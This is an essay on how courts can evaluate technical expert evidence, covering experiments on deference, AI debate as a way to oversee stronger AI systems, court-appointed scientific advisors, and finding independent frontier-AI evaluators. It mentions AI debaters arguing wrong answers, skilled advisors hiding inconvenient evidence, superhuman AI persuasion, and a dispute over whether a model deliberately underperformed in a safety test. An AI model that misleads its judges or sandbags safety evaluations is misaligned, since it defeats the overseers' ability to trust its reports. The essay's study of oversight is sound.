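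The totals barely differ, although one judge checks the advice and the other defers to it. Which judge does better depends on the expert's accuracy. With an expert who is right only half the time, the deferential judge gets 50 correct answers, fewer than when deciding alone, while the judge who checks still gets 70. With an expert who is right on 90 questions, the deferential judge gets 90 and the judge who checks gets 86, because checking leads to rejecting too much good advice. The two judges do equally well when the expert is right about 83 percent of the time.

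An experiment in which the expert is always right cannot show whether laypeople understood the advice or simply followed it. Teaching a judge to question experts may not help much when the experts are excellent, but a generalist judge usually cannot tell whether they are, and so has much more to gain from the teaching.

The same measure shows a weakness in the safeguards that courts trust most. Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's methods. An opposing expert who points out the flaws appears to make them more skeptical of expert evidence without making them better at telling sound research from unsound. This skepticism protects people from bad experts but also leads them to ignore good ones. Jurors who enjoy thinking hard seem to understand the problem of a missing control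 group more readily than others.

### Two experts who both know the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, used mathematics questions to avoid the problem of not knowing the correct verdict. They gave 324 students multiple-choice problems from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students won 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a question blank. A control group worked alone.

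In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students to act as experts for each problem and showed them the answer. One earned 50 cents for every student who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. Everyone knew about these payments, but the other students did not know which expert was which, and either expert could lie. Economic theory predicts that listeners in this position will ignore both experts.

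When the experts could only name an answer, the students' chance of being right rose by an estimated 14 percentage points over the control group, but the margin of error just included zero, so the effect may not be real. The students did benefit when the experts agreed. Both experts lied together only twice, and hearing the truth from both raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 points. This somewhat supports the joint statements that Australian judges ask for. If two people with opposite interests agree on a fact, a listener can usually rely on it without understanding why it is true.

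Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules, with much larger effects on the students' chance of a correct answer:

| Rule added to the contest | Estimated gain over working alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Each expert loses $15 for lying | 56 |
| Each expert loses $1 for lying | 51 |
| The experimenters correct every false statement | 54 |
| The experimenters correct false statements half the time | 23 |
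| The same, with a $1 fine for a lie they catch | 46 |
| The experts exchange reasons, free of charge | 44 |

The fines worked by making the experts honest, and the smallest fine did nearly as well as the largest. In the exchange of reasons, each expert could give up to three reasons and answer the other's, and the students read the transcript. The expert who profited from mistakes still lied every time, but the students did far better than when they heard two answers without reasons, apparently because they could see which argument was sound.

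Boudreau and McCubbins compare the fines in their experiment with perjury penalties and damaged reputations, and the corrections with cross-examination. Courts' safeguards are weaker than these comparisons suggest. The experts in the experiment knew the right answer, so a wrong statement was a lie. Opposing scientists in court often believe what they say, and perjury law is little use against a sincere mistake. Cross-examination also doesn't replace a false statement with a true one before the listener hears it, as the corrections did. The exchange of reasons is the closest match to a real dispute, so its limits matter more.

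Those limits appeared when Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, divided the same kind of data by the difficulty of the problem. They called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. On easy problems, students who read the experts' reasons earned an estimated 45 cents a question, close to the 50-cent maximum. On hard ones they earned 12 cents, against 2 cents for students working alone and 13 cents for students who heard only the experts' answers, so the reasons added nothing. If nobody had left a question blank, 12 cents would mean that about 62 percent of the answers were right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the students could not follow the arguments on hard problems, or that the experts had stopped arguing about the problem and were accusing each other of lying.

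Boudreau and McCubbins were more optimistic about weaker students. With two bare answers, students with test scores above the median earned 19 cents a question and the others earned 7 cents, a statistically significant gap. With reasons, the gap was no longer significant, and they concluded that it had closed. But it was still 7 cents when reasons were free and 11 cents when the experts had to pay to give them, and the data were too noisy to rule out a gap about as large as before. It is safer to conclude that reasons helped both groups, and that weaker students may still have benefited less than stronger ones from hearing the truth argued.

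### AI systems that argue opposite answers

AI safety researchers later ran very similar experiments to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal, which OpenAI researchers published in 2018, was to have two systems debate in front of a human judge. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

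*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on difficult reading questions about a text they could not see. Debaters could see the text and show the judge short quotations. In a debate, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, while a single advisor argued for the right answer only half the time. With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single advisor. Debates were also about a third shorter. A comparison of human and AI debaters suggested that more skill helps the judge in a debate but harms a judge who has only one advisor, because a skilled advisor is better at hiding inconvenient passages.

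Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges who had not read the text were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time with no help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

These figures are dated, since the debaters were much weaker than current systems. They also overstate debate's advantage for courts, because the single advisor argued the wrong side half the time and most judges would appoint a much better one. Suppose the judges in the 2023 experiment had been right 94 percent of the time with an honest advisor and 54 percent with a dishonest one, an invented split that gives the same average of 74. With an advisor who was honest nine times out of ten, they would have been right 90 percent of the time, compared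 with 84 percent for debate. Debate protects better against a bad expert, but a court that can find a good one may not need it.

The hidden text also matters, because a debater could win by producing a quotation that settled the question, and even a judge with no special knowledge could recognize it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as the judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single advisor who had to argue a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on questions about a hidden text, but the results were mixed when the judge already had the same information and lacked only the ability to use it well. A judge reviewing an agency's technical file is mostly in this second position, because the judge can read the file.

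Researchers then turned to questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views to assess factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change after talking to either one AI advisor or two that disagreed. Debate improved accuracy over a single advisor by 4 to 10 percent, depending on the subject, and helped people with mainstream beliefs more than skeptics. This is encouraging, but the effect was smaller than in the reading experiments. The claims also had answers that specialists broadly accepted, whereas disputes over what a new AI model can do often don't.

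### Persuasion is not accuracy

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither result shows whether the listeners' beliefs became more accurate, since a system that can raise money for a good charity can presumably also raise it for a bad one.

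In debate experiments, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped the judge, but both sides had improved together. The danger arises when only one side in a lawsuit has a highly persuasive system to draft its briefs and prepare its experts, because the judge is then closer to the position of someone with a single skilled advisor who may be wrong. A company that builds the most capable models could easily have better systems than the authority that regulates it. The authority could also have the better systems if it runs the models itself.

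People's confidence in a procedure is an equally poor guide. Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, proposed a science court that combined the adversarial method with inquiry led by the court. In his experiments, people in the role of litigants preferred it to other ways of protecting scientific evidence, and thought it more accurate and more legitimate. Those are good reasons to expect people to accept its rulings, but he measured only perceived accuracy, and people could rate a court as accurate even if it made more mistakes than the alternatives.

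### From students to judges

Professional judges have advantages that the people in these experiments lacked. They can take weeks instead of 60 seconds, send written questions, and reread passages. They have to publish reasons, which makes it harder to side with a witness for being likable. They also have long practice in noticing when a lawyer or witness changes the subject without saying so.

None of this gives judges scientific knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* lists judges and lawyers, along with juries, among those who evaluate the quality of expert evidence poorly. Sevier recounts the English case of Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted of murdering her two baby sons. A pediatrician had put the odds of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. He had squared the odds of a single death, 1 in 8,543, as if the two deaths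 were unrelated, although shared genes or surroundings might make a second death more likely. Her first appeal failed in 2000, even though the judges had time, a written record and no impatient jury. She stayed in prison until another appeal court overturned the convictions in 2003.

Some findings seem likely to carry over to judges. Points on which opponents agree should be as reliable for a judge as for a student. Written reasons should help when a careful reader can follow the whole argument, as in a dispute over whether a calculation used the wrong total. The weak results on hard mathematics suggest that written reasons may help much less in other disputes. If experts disagree about whether an AI model deliberately underperformed in a safety test, a long exchange of reports may leave the judge little better informed than the experts' bare conclusions would.

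The experiments do not cover the task a judge performs when reviewing an agency. Participants had to choose the right answer, whereas a reviewing judge has to decide whether the agency reached its answer by acceptable reasoning, and may have to uphold a decision that is probably wrong. None of these studies tested a long administrative record, an advisor who speaks to the judge in private, or a special master's report.

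A suitable test would be fairly easy to design. The Federal Judicial Center could give a few hundred judges a shortened licensing file of perhaps 150 pages. Half the files would contain a planted flaw serious enough to make the decision unlawful, such as a leak of test questions that the agency ignored despite an objection, and the other half would be sound. Some judges would work alone. Others would get a tutorial, a neutral expert's report or an exchange of reports between opposing experts. In some of the cases with expert help, the experts would miss the flaw or report one that did not exist.

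The researchers would then compare how often judges sent back flawed files and sound ones. If a neutral expert's warning raised both rates by the same amount, the judges would be deferring to the expert. The expert would be worth the cost only if the rate for flawed files rose much more than the rate for sound ones, even when some of the warnings were false.

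## Giving an appeals court its own experts in agency cases

Challenges to federal agencies' decisions often go straight to a court of appeals, where the technical help available to trial judges doesn't work well. Appeals courts don't hear witnesses, so a Rule 706 expert could not testify, and the administrative record closed when the agency made its decision. Rule 48 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets an appeals court appoint a special master, but only for side issues that arise in the appeal. A technical advisor would work better, because an advisor adds no evidence. But a trial judge who hires an advisor normally hears the parties' experts as well, while in an agency case the advisor might be the only scientist the judges spoke to.

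Appeals judges mostly teach themselves the technical material. Ginsburg writes that the selected documents in a technical case often fill four to eight volumes, and that the papers in one case arrived in a box that had held 5,000 sheets. Judge Wald once worked through twelve books from the Library of Congress to learn how a hydroelectric dam works. Trubatch pointed out in *Informed Judicial Decisionmaking* (1985) that the ban on ex parte communications kept her from talking for even five minutes with an expert who had no part in the case. The Supreme Court has relied instead on briefs from outsiders. According to Haw, in *Amicus Briefs and the Sherman Act*, these briefs supplied the economic information and reasoning behind the Court's recent changes to antitrust policy.

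### Judge Leventhal's scientific aide

Harold Leventhal, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, proposed giving appeals courts their own experts in a 1974 article on environmental cases. He and his colleague David Bazelon disagreed about how judges without scientific training should control agencies. Bazelon wanted to make agencies follow more careful procedures, while Leventhal wanted judges to learn enough to test an agency's reasoning. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a nuclear power case, the Supreme Court ruled that courts generally cannot impose procedures beyond those Congress requires, which left judges little choice but to examine agencies' reasoning.

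Leventhal wanted appeals courts to have an aide who was "a kind of hybrid between a master and a scientific law clerk". The aide would help the judges understand the record, like a translator from an obscure language, but would not give evidence or settle technical questions. Courts could recruit aides from the scientific community for particular cases or keep a permanent pool.

Suppose an agency relied on a computer model of how smoke spreads from a factory's chimney, and the factory's owner said the model was useless. The aide could explain that the model assumes flat ground and show the judges the page where the agency discussed hills. The judges would then decide whether that discussion was reasonable, and the aide would not have to say whether the model was right.

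Leventhal accepted that an aide might influence a judge too much, but he was not very worried. An appeals court asks only whether the agency's view of the facts had a rational basis, so its aide need not say which scientist is correct. Three judges also hear each case, and he expected them to bring different perspectives to a technical issue.

Justice Breyer revived the idea in a December 2003 lecture on economics, which judges need in order to review decisions about telephone networks and information technology. He asked whether courts could better determine "the outer bounds of what is reasonable" if they could hire experts more easily, and suggested that appeals courts might sometimes hire them. He did not recommend that the Supreme Court do so.

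Breyer imagined that the parties might suggest the experts and could add their own experts' views to those of the court's expert. Ginsburg treats Breyer's plan and Leventhal's as the same, with an expert who advises the judges in confidence and never meets the parties. That seems unfair to Breyer, since the parties could hardly supplement an opinion they had not seen.

### Standing masters and a judicial science office

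Joel Yellin, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a permanent body with more power than Leventhal's aide. In *High technology and the courts* (1981), he concluded from the history of nuclear regulation that courts had to review the substance of agencies' decisions and that judges could not do this unaided. He proposed a board of masters trained in both science and law, to which appeals courts would refer technical questions. Ginsburg adds that the masters' findings would stand unless they were clearly erroneous, and that the masters could also suggest standards for agencies' technical work.

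Two years later, Yellin's *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* described the procedure in two stages. The masters would first answer technical questions from the court. They would then study the record in the context of the whole case, discuss open scientific questions informally with other specialists, and report on what these might mean for future lawsuits.

Yellin gave examples of judges who made mistakes without such help. In 1974, the D.C. Circuit wrongly wrote that a large reactor accident could happen only if the emergency cooling system failed. He also criticized the reasoning on both sides of *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, the nuclear waste case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate gave no weight to its own uncertainty. Bazelon, who ruled against the Commission in the appeals court, had counted the uncertainty as a cost without explaining how he converted it.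 A master could have warned him about that gap. But the Supreme Court reversed his ruling mainly out of deference to the Commission, so a better theory of risk would probably not have saved it.

The masters' informal conversations are the weakest part of the plan, because they would bring in opinions from outside the record that neither side had heard. Judge Wald rejected standing masters as a departure from the adversary system. She preferred to call the parties and their experts back after oral argument, once the judge writing the opinion had found the gaps and contradictions in the record. Leventhal had done something similar in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), when he let the parties comment on a proposed opinion. Yellin liked Wald's suggestion but doubted that appeals judges could spare enough time to make a big difference. Wald's approach would still require the fewest resources of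 these ideas and is the easiest to defend, provided the judges let the experts explain only what is already in the record.

Trubatch, who had a doctorate as well as a law degree and worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed a Judicial Office for Understanding Science and Technology. Judges would deal only with people trained in both law and science, whom he called facilitators. A judge might ask whether substantial evidence in the record supported a particular finding. The facilitator would turn this into precise technical questions for a second group, the subject experts, and bring back the answer in a form the judge could use.

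The office would write a memorandum before the oral argument, much as a law clerk does on legal points. Trubatch listed twelve tasks, most of them checks on how the agency used its own file. The staff would identify unavoidable scientific uncertainties, describe how the agency dealt with them, and say whether it had relied on a selection of evidence that distorted the picture. They could finish a calculation if it followed directly from figures in the record. Every statement by an expert would have to cite the record, and the facilitators would check the citations. The court could send the memorandum to the parties for comment.

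One of the twelve tasks was to supply material for judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact without evidence. Trubatch would have extended this to major studies that any specialist should know. That might be harmless in a mature field, but AI specialists often disagree about whether a widely read paper from last year is correct, so an office that introduced such a paper would be adding evidence.

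Trubatch thought the facilitators would keep the experts from influencing judges too much. His evidence came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where one office gave the five commissioners technical advice, and lawyers and scientists in another checked that the advice kept to the record and represented the parties' views accurately. This shows that the work can be divided this way. But the commissioners, unlike judges, ran the agency and were supposed to use its expertise, and Trubatch worked in the office that did the checking.

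He suggested a trial of two or three years on cases about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, after which the judges would say whether the office had helped. Their answers would measure their satisfaction, which may have little to do with whether they understood the cases better. Congress has set up neither this office nor Yellin's board.

### Ginsburg's five objections

Ginsburg replied to Leventhal and Breyer in his 2010 article. He accepted that technical cases are hard, and thought it would still be a mistake for appeals courts to consult experts, for five reasons:

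- Private advice conflicts with the adversary system, because the parties cannot hear it or answer it.
- The expert might in effect decide the case, although Article III gives that power only to judges.
- The court would come to prefer its own expert's view over the agency's, although the law requires it to defer to the agency.
- Reliance on specialists would sacrifice the advantages of generalist judges.
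- The arrangement would not work in practice, because judges would struggle to know what kind of expert they needed and whom to choose.

### The abandoned tutorial in the Microsoft appeal

Ginsburg's evidence for the first objection comes from his own court, the D.C. Circuit. In 2000, it was preparing to hear Microsoft's appeal in the government's antitrust case. One important question was whether Microsoft had bound its web browser so tightly to Windows that nobody could remove it without crippling the operating system. That October, the court told the parties that it was thinking of having an independent expert explain the fundamentals of computing to the judges before oral argument, and asked for their views.

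The parties agreed a session could be useful, but they feared the expert would touch on the disputed issues, so they asked to see the presentation first. The court then dropped the idea. Ginsburg thinks a preview would have turned into a small trial, with one side or the other challenging much of what the expert planned to say.

The episode shows that parties with a lot at stake won't accept teaching they have not checked, but not that checking would have failed, because the court gave up before trying it. The judges could have asked the expert for a ten-page script, let each side mark the passages it disputed, and cut those passages. The rest would have explained little more than what an operating system does, but that might have been enough for judges who did not know. It would not have told them whether the browser could be removed, but a tutorial should not answer that question anyway.

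The objection is therefore strong against an aide who advises in private, but much weaker against a memorandum that the parties can correct. Giving them that chance seems worth some loss of frankness in an agency case, where no party's expert will testify before the judges and an aide's mistake could easily go unnoticed.

### One advisor and three judges

In Ginsburg's example, an expert who explained to the judges how a hydraulic pump works would do no harm, because they could find the same facts in a book. The danger of influence arises when the answer is uncertain. Suppose an agency says that car manufacturers can cut emissions by a certain amount within five years, and the manufacturers deny it. Nobody knows who is right, including the manufacturers. An expert who helps the judges with that question gives them a judgment rather than a fact, and an expert who tries to explain why the parties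 disagree is likely to drift towards saying who is right.

Leventhal's answer was that three judges hear each case. Ginsburg doubts that this helps if they all rely on the same expert, and some arithmetic shows why. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote if the voters decide independently and each is right more often than not. If each of three judges is independently right 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. The table shows how an advisor changes that figure. The percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how often appeals judges are right on technical questions.

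| How the panel decides | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three judges, each right 70 percent of the time, decide independently | 78.4 percent |
| All three follow one advisor who is right 70 percent of the time | 70 percent |
| Two follow that advisor and the third decides independently | 70 percent |
| One follows that advisor and the other two decide independently | 78.4 percent |
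| All three follow an advisor who is right 85 percent of the time | 85 percent |
| An advisor's teaching makes each judge right 75 percent of the time, and they still decide independently | 84.4 percent |

If two or more judges on a three-judge panel follow the same advisor, they form a majority, so the panel is only as accurate as that advisor and the benefit of having three judges disappears. If only one judge consults the advisor, the panel loses nothing in principle, but in practice the other two may go along with the one judge who seems to understand the science.

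The figures also support having an advisor in some cases. A panel that follows someone who is right more than 78.4 percent of the time does better than these judges do alone. On a subject so difficult that each judge is right only half the time, a majority vote of three is also right half the time, and any advisor who does better than chance will help. The last row is the most useful for designing an aide's job. An aide who made each judge slightly more accurate, without telling them the answer, would do about as much good as an advisor who was right 84 percent of the time and whom the judges followed blindly.

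Real judges are less independent than this, because they read the same briefs and talk to each other. Suppose shared briefs led them all to the same answer on half the questions, and that answer was still right 70 percent of the time. The majority would then be right 74.2 percent of the time overall. An advisor would lower such a panel's accuracy less than Leventhal's critics might fear, though the panel would also protect less against error than he hoped.

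### Deference before and after *Loper Bright*

Ginsburg's third objection rested partly on *Chevron*, which was still in force in 2010. *Loper Bright* removed that support by ending the deference that a court's expert might have undercut.

The rest of the objection still holds, because courts must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Ginsburg's example is the law on hydroelectric dams, which requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to give "equal consideration" to energy conservation, wildlife and recreation as well as power. Nobody can measure these against each other, so a court accepts any plausible account from the agency that is consistent with the statute and the record. An expert hired by the court would give a different account, from a personal point of view, which would be legally irrelevant but hard for the judges to ignore.

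Narrowly defining the aide's job can meet much of this objection. The aide could tell the judges that the agency never discussed a study on page 412 of the record, which is what arbitrary-and-capricious review needs, but would not be allowed to tell them that the study was right. Judges can sometimes find such omissions without help. In 2004, Ginsburg's court struck down a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the safety agency had not properly considered the drivers' health. The judges also noticed that the agency had raised the daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven, although its statistics showed crash risk rising steeply after the eighth hour, and that its cost-benefit analysis left out the fatigue that builds up during a long drive.

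Some questions of law fall between these categories. *Loper Bright* did not say how much respect judges owe an agency's reading of a statute when it rests on technical facts. *De Novo Review Is Working*, by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that supports the ruling, calls this uncertainty a more pressing issue than courts avoiding the new rule. A neutral aide would be especially useful on such questions, for example whether a retrained AI model is a new "system". Ginsburg's worry about Article III would also be especially serious here, because the court has to settle the statute's meaning for itself.

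Ginsburg's second reason for deference was that agencies answer to an elected President. The National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, changes its view of what counts as coercing voters whenever the other party gains a majority on it. He thought judges should leave such choices to the Board even though it had little expertise in them. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens this argument from accountability, because the President now controls such agencies more directly. It weakens the argument from expertise, and staff cuts may weaken that argument further. A National Academies workshop on *Loper Bright* also discussed how staff cuts affect agencies' ability to respond to the ruling. If an agency has lost the scientists who once wrote its explanations, judges have more reason to want someone who can tell them how little technical support the file contains.

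The other four objections never depended on *Chevron*, so they still apply after the ruling. It may even make the Article III objection more pressing, since judges who must exercise independent judgment on the law should not let an expert decide legal questions for them.

### Generalist judges and the choice of expert

Ginsburg values generalist judges partly because lawyers have to explain things to them. A Harvard specialist in information technology told him that he looked in the law reports instead of the technical journals when he needed a clear description of a complicated technology. Generalists also carry ideas from one industry to another. Judges who knew how the law made telephone companies share their networks with competitors could recognize the same problem in gas pipelines. Generalists are also harder for an industry to win over, because they have few social ties to it and do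 not expect to work in it.

These are good reasons not to replace generalist judges with specialists, but they count for less against an aide who helps in a few cases a year. The lawyers would still have to persuade the judges, and the judges would still have to write an opinion the public could read. The worry about industry's influence applies more directly, because the aides would be specialists themselves.

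The first practical problem is choosing the expert's field. If a regulator sets the price at which a telephone company must lease its lines to competitors, the court might need an engineer, an economist, a cost accountant or a financial analyst, and the judges might need expert help to decide which. They would then have to choose a person by credentials, because they could not assess the person's work. Ginsburg quotes a brief in which the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the Supreme Court that scientists are trained to look at the strength of the data rather than at credentials. If the field contains rival schools, the court would need an expert from each, and those experts would repeat the parties' dispute in private.

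Trubatch's facilitators would solve the first of these problems, since choosing the right specialist is part of their job. He also argued that much of the work needs no specialist, because anyone with scientific training could check whether an agency's analysis was consistent and logical. That would often be enough under a deferential standard of review. When specialists belong to rival schools of thought, an aide could describe the disagreement and say whether the agency had acknowledged it, but the parties would need to see that description in case it favored one school.

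### Proposals since *Loper Bright*

In *Scientific and Technical Expertise After Loper Bright* (2025), the law professor Sapna Kumar makes the main recent case for giving appeals courts their own experts. She argues that *Chevron* supported a sensible partnership in which agencies with specialist staff interpreted technical statutes and generalist judges supervised them. Now the judges must interpret these statutes themselves, although they are poorly equipped to understand the science. She fears that they will have more work or, worse, will fall back on their partisan preferences.

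She offers Congress two remedies. It can expressly give agencies the power to interpret particular terms where the Constitution allows, and it can let appeals courts hire neutral experts with relevant backgrounds for administrative cases. She expects such experts to reduce the judges' workload, improve their decisions and ensure that the judges interpret statutes independently.

The last claim is the most debatable. A judge who accepts an expert's account of a technical term because it sounds authoritative is no more independent than one who accepted the agency's account under *Chevron*, and the agency at least had a statutory duty to get it right. An expert would make judges more independent only by helping them see what each side's reading would mean in practice. In Justice Kagan's "protein" example, the expert could list the substances each definition would include or exclude. The judges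 could then use the rest of the statute to choose between the definitions.

The problem may also be smaller than Kumar feared. In the Center for Progressive Reform (2026) study of lower-court cases, Goodwin and Holm describe an emerging consensus that *Loper Bright* has changed case outcomes less than people expected, and rhetoric more.

If Congress did pass such a law, it would have to settle several questions raised by Ginsburg's objections, most importantly whether the parties see the expert's advice. A sensible statute would require a written memorandum, confine it to the record, give both sides a short period to correct it, and forbid the expert to recommend an outcome. The judiciary should pay the expert, because a company that could be billed might also seek some say in choosing one.

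Michele Neitz, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, went further in *Regulating Emergent Tech After Loper Bright*, a 2024 interview in Berkeley Technology Law Journal. She proposed that judges have a full-time technology expert in chambers. Congress and the executive branch already have such experts, and one who is already on staff when a difficult case arrives can prepare the judge without the pressure of a deadline. She also wants Congress to create special technology courts, which federal judges could volunteer to join. She would model the judges' training on a California working group on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, which included officials, people from industry, privacy and security specialists, and academics.

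Neitz worries that *Loper Bright* will favor companies that can afford years of litigation over startups that cannot. An expert in chambers might reduce that advantage, because the judge would depend less on the better-funded side for explanations. But Neitz would use the expert for everything from drones and 3D printing to AI, and nobody knows all of these well. She relies on judges' discretion to avoid hiring someone biased for or against an industry, which is a weak safeguard if the parties never learn what the expert says. Unlike an advisor hired for one case, a permanent expert could also tilt every technology case the judge decides.

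### Courts with technically trained judges

Some courts appoint technical experts as judges. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and hears patent cases for most EU countries, has judges with technical degrees and experience as well as judges trained in law. Its appeal panels normally have three legal judges and two technical judges from the relevant field. Many of its first-instance panels have three legal judges, and either side can ask for a technical judge to join them. Technical judges come from a pool, so the court can assign a chemist to a drug case and an engineer to a phone case. Many work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest.

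Sweden's land and environment courts normally hear a case with a legally trained judge, a technical judge and two other members with relevant experience. Technical judges also sit in the appeal court above them. All these members vote, so the parties at least know who is deciding. But the parties cannot cross-examine a judge, and a technical judge might give the other members their views on the chemistry only in private. Ginsburg's objection about the adversary system therefore applies to these courts too.

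The Swedish courts also have a different task from an American appeals court. They can replace an authority's decision with their own, and have long decided some permit applications themselves. Technical judges suit that work. An American court with the same members would have to resist substituting its own decisions for the agency's, as would the specialist science court that Jurs proposed. In discussing proposals for an American environmental court, GAO wrote that the federal courts' main role was to evaluate whether the Environmental Protection Agency had followed a reasonable process, not to decide scientific validity. Judges who only evaluate the process need less expertise.

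There is little evidence that trained judges decide better. Baye and Wright studied American antitrust cases and found that parties were significantly less likely to appeal decisions by judges with basic training in economics than decisions by untrained judges. Appeals were significantly more likely when a case involved complex economic evidence. Baye and Wright concluded that some antitrust cases are probably too complicated for generalist judges.

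But the rate of appeals is an indirect measure. Losing parties may appeal less because the decision is right, or because a confident opinion about economics is harder to attack. Judges who choose to take an economics course may also differ from those who don't. And the finding concerns brief training for generalist judges, so it supports the judges' tutorial more directly than it supports putting engineers on the bench.

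Researchers could compare how often the Unified Patent Court's appeal court reversed first-instance panels that had a technical judge with how often it reversed panels that did not. They would have to adjust for case difficulty, because parties probably ask for a technical judge in the harder cases. The appeal court's own technical judges might also be more willing to agree with a colleague who shares their training.

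The United States already has a modest version of the idea. The Federal Circuit took over a patent appeals court whose technical assistants served all the judges, and Trubatch cited them as an existing example of scientific staff in an appeals court. A President could also appoint a computer scientist to the D.C. Circuit, because the Constitution sets no professional qualifications for federal judges. But that judge would spend most of the year on other subjects and would serve for life, while the technology changed every few months. A pool of part-time specialists, like the Unified Patent Court's, would stay more current. Its members would lack the life tenure that Article III requires, though, so Congress could probably let them advise appeals judges but not vote with them.

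## Finding independent experts on frontier AI

Rule 706 experts, advisors and masters are useful only if a judge can find people who understand the subject and do not depend on either side. In toxicology or economics, a judge who makes the effort can usually find them. It is harder for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because a handful of companies build and own them. Most people who have worked with such a model before its release were employed or invited by its developer.

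### The AAAS project

In autumn 1998 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society with about 144,000 members, began a five-year trial of Court Appointed Scientific Experts (CASE), a service that referred experts to federal judges. Two foundations paid for it, a federal appeals judge chaired its advisory committee, and Justice Breyer endorsed it.

According to Hess, a judge who wanted an expert, either to testify or to advise in private, contacted the project's staff, who recommended someone. The staff could do this quickly because committees had already done the time-consuming work. One committee had recruited scientists who were willing to serve and could explain their field to outsiders. Others had drafted questionnaires on conflicts of interest and written guides to court procedure. Before recommending anyone, the staff considered whether the person suited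 the role, would work well with the judge and was impartial in that case.

Hess predicted in 2001 that judges would appoint more advisors as a result. AAAS does not seem to have published a count of the judges who asked for help, or an account of how the project ended. The clearest public record of a request is a short order by a Nebraska judge, Kopf (2003), in *Carhart v. Ashcroft*, a challenge to the federal ban on what its supporters called partial-birth abortion. Kopf's staff asked the Federal Judicial Center how to find independent experts, and the Center referred them to AAAS, which offered to help choose one or more for free. The lawyers on both sides opposed the idea, although none objected to AAAS or its project. Kopf agreed not to hire anyone for the time being and set a ten-day trial.

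CASE had done its part, but the judge still had no expert. A referral service helps only judges who want an expert and can't find one, and relatively few judges in the 1993 survey gave that difficulty as a reason appointments were rare. Schachtman reports in *AAAS Conference on Scientific Evidence and the Courts* that Joe Cecil, who co-wrote the survey, later judged that experiments with court-appointed experts had often failed or had modest success at best. AAAS still places scientists in government through fellowships, but its 2023–24 class of more than 100 people had only one judicial fellow.

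### Where the specialists work

Judges have found advisors at research institutions. In a criminal case over trade secrets about the cancer drug Taxol, the judge went to the National Cancer Institute. The advisor in the California teachers' case came from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. In the Oregon breast implant cases, Judge Jones first enlisted a doctor with a research degree to help him screen the candidates. A judge in an AI case could similarly ask a senior computer scientist to help screen candidates, since that person would know which ones had tested large models and which had only written about them.

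University researchers are the obvious first choice because, although some take company grants or free computing, a tenured professor does not need an AI company's goodwill to keep a job. Most of them have never used the strongest models before release or with the safety filters off, but this matters less for some questions than for others. To assess a test of whether a model helps novices plan a dangerous experiment, for example, the judge mainly needs a statistician and a microbiologist, and thousands of both have never dealt with an AI company. The judge then needs an AI specialist only for the remaining questions, such as whether the testers prompted the model skillfully enough to bring out what it could do.

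Independent evaluators have more of that skill. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit whose measurements include how long a task AI systems can complete. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, an early profile, reported that its founder, Beth Barnes, had spent three years at OpenAI and left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop such tests. She also said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so her past employment might concern OpenAI's lawyers more than opposing counsel. When the profile was published, METR had 20 employees and had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government had also brought METR in as a partner when the government began testing models.

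Government institutes avoid the problem of company money. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. But it can test unreleased models only if the companies agree, because no British law requires them to provide access. It also recruits from the laboratories. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. A British official would be an awkward choice to advise an American court on an American agency's decision, and US security clearances normally go only to US citizens. Staff of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have a worse problem, because an AGI authority would probably use their tests or hire them, making them colleagues of one of the parties.

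Courts have few people to choose from. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. That estimate is rough and depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. There must be even fewer outsiders with hands-on experience of unreleased models, and many of them have worked inside the companies on terms the companies helped to set.

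### Embedded evaluators

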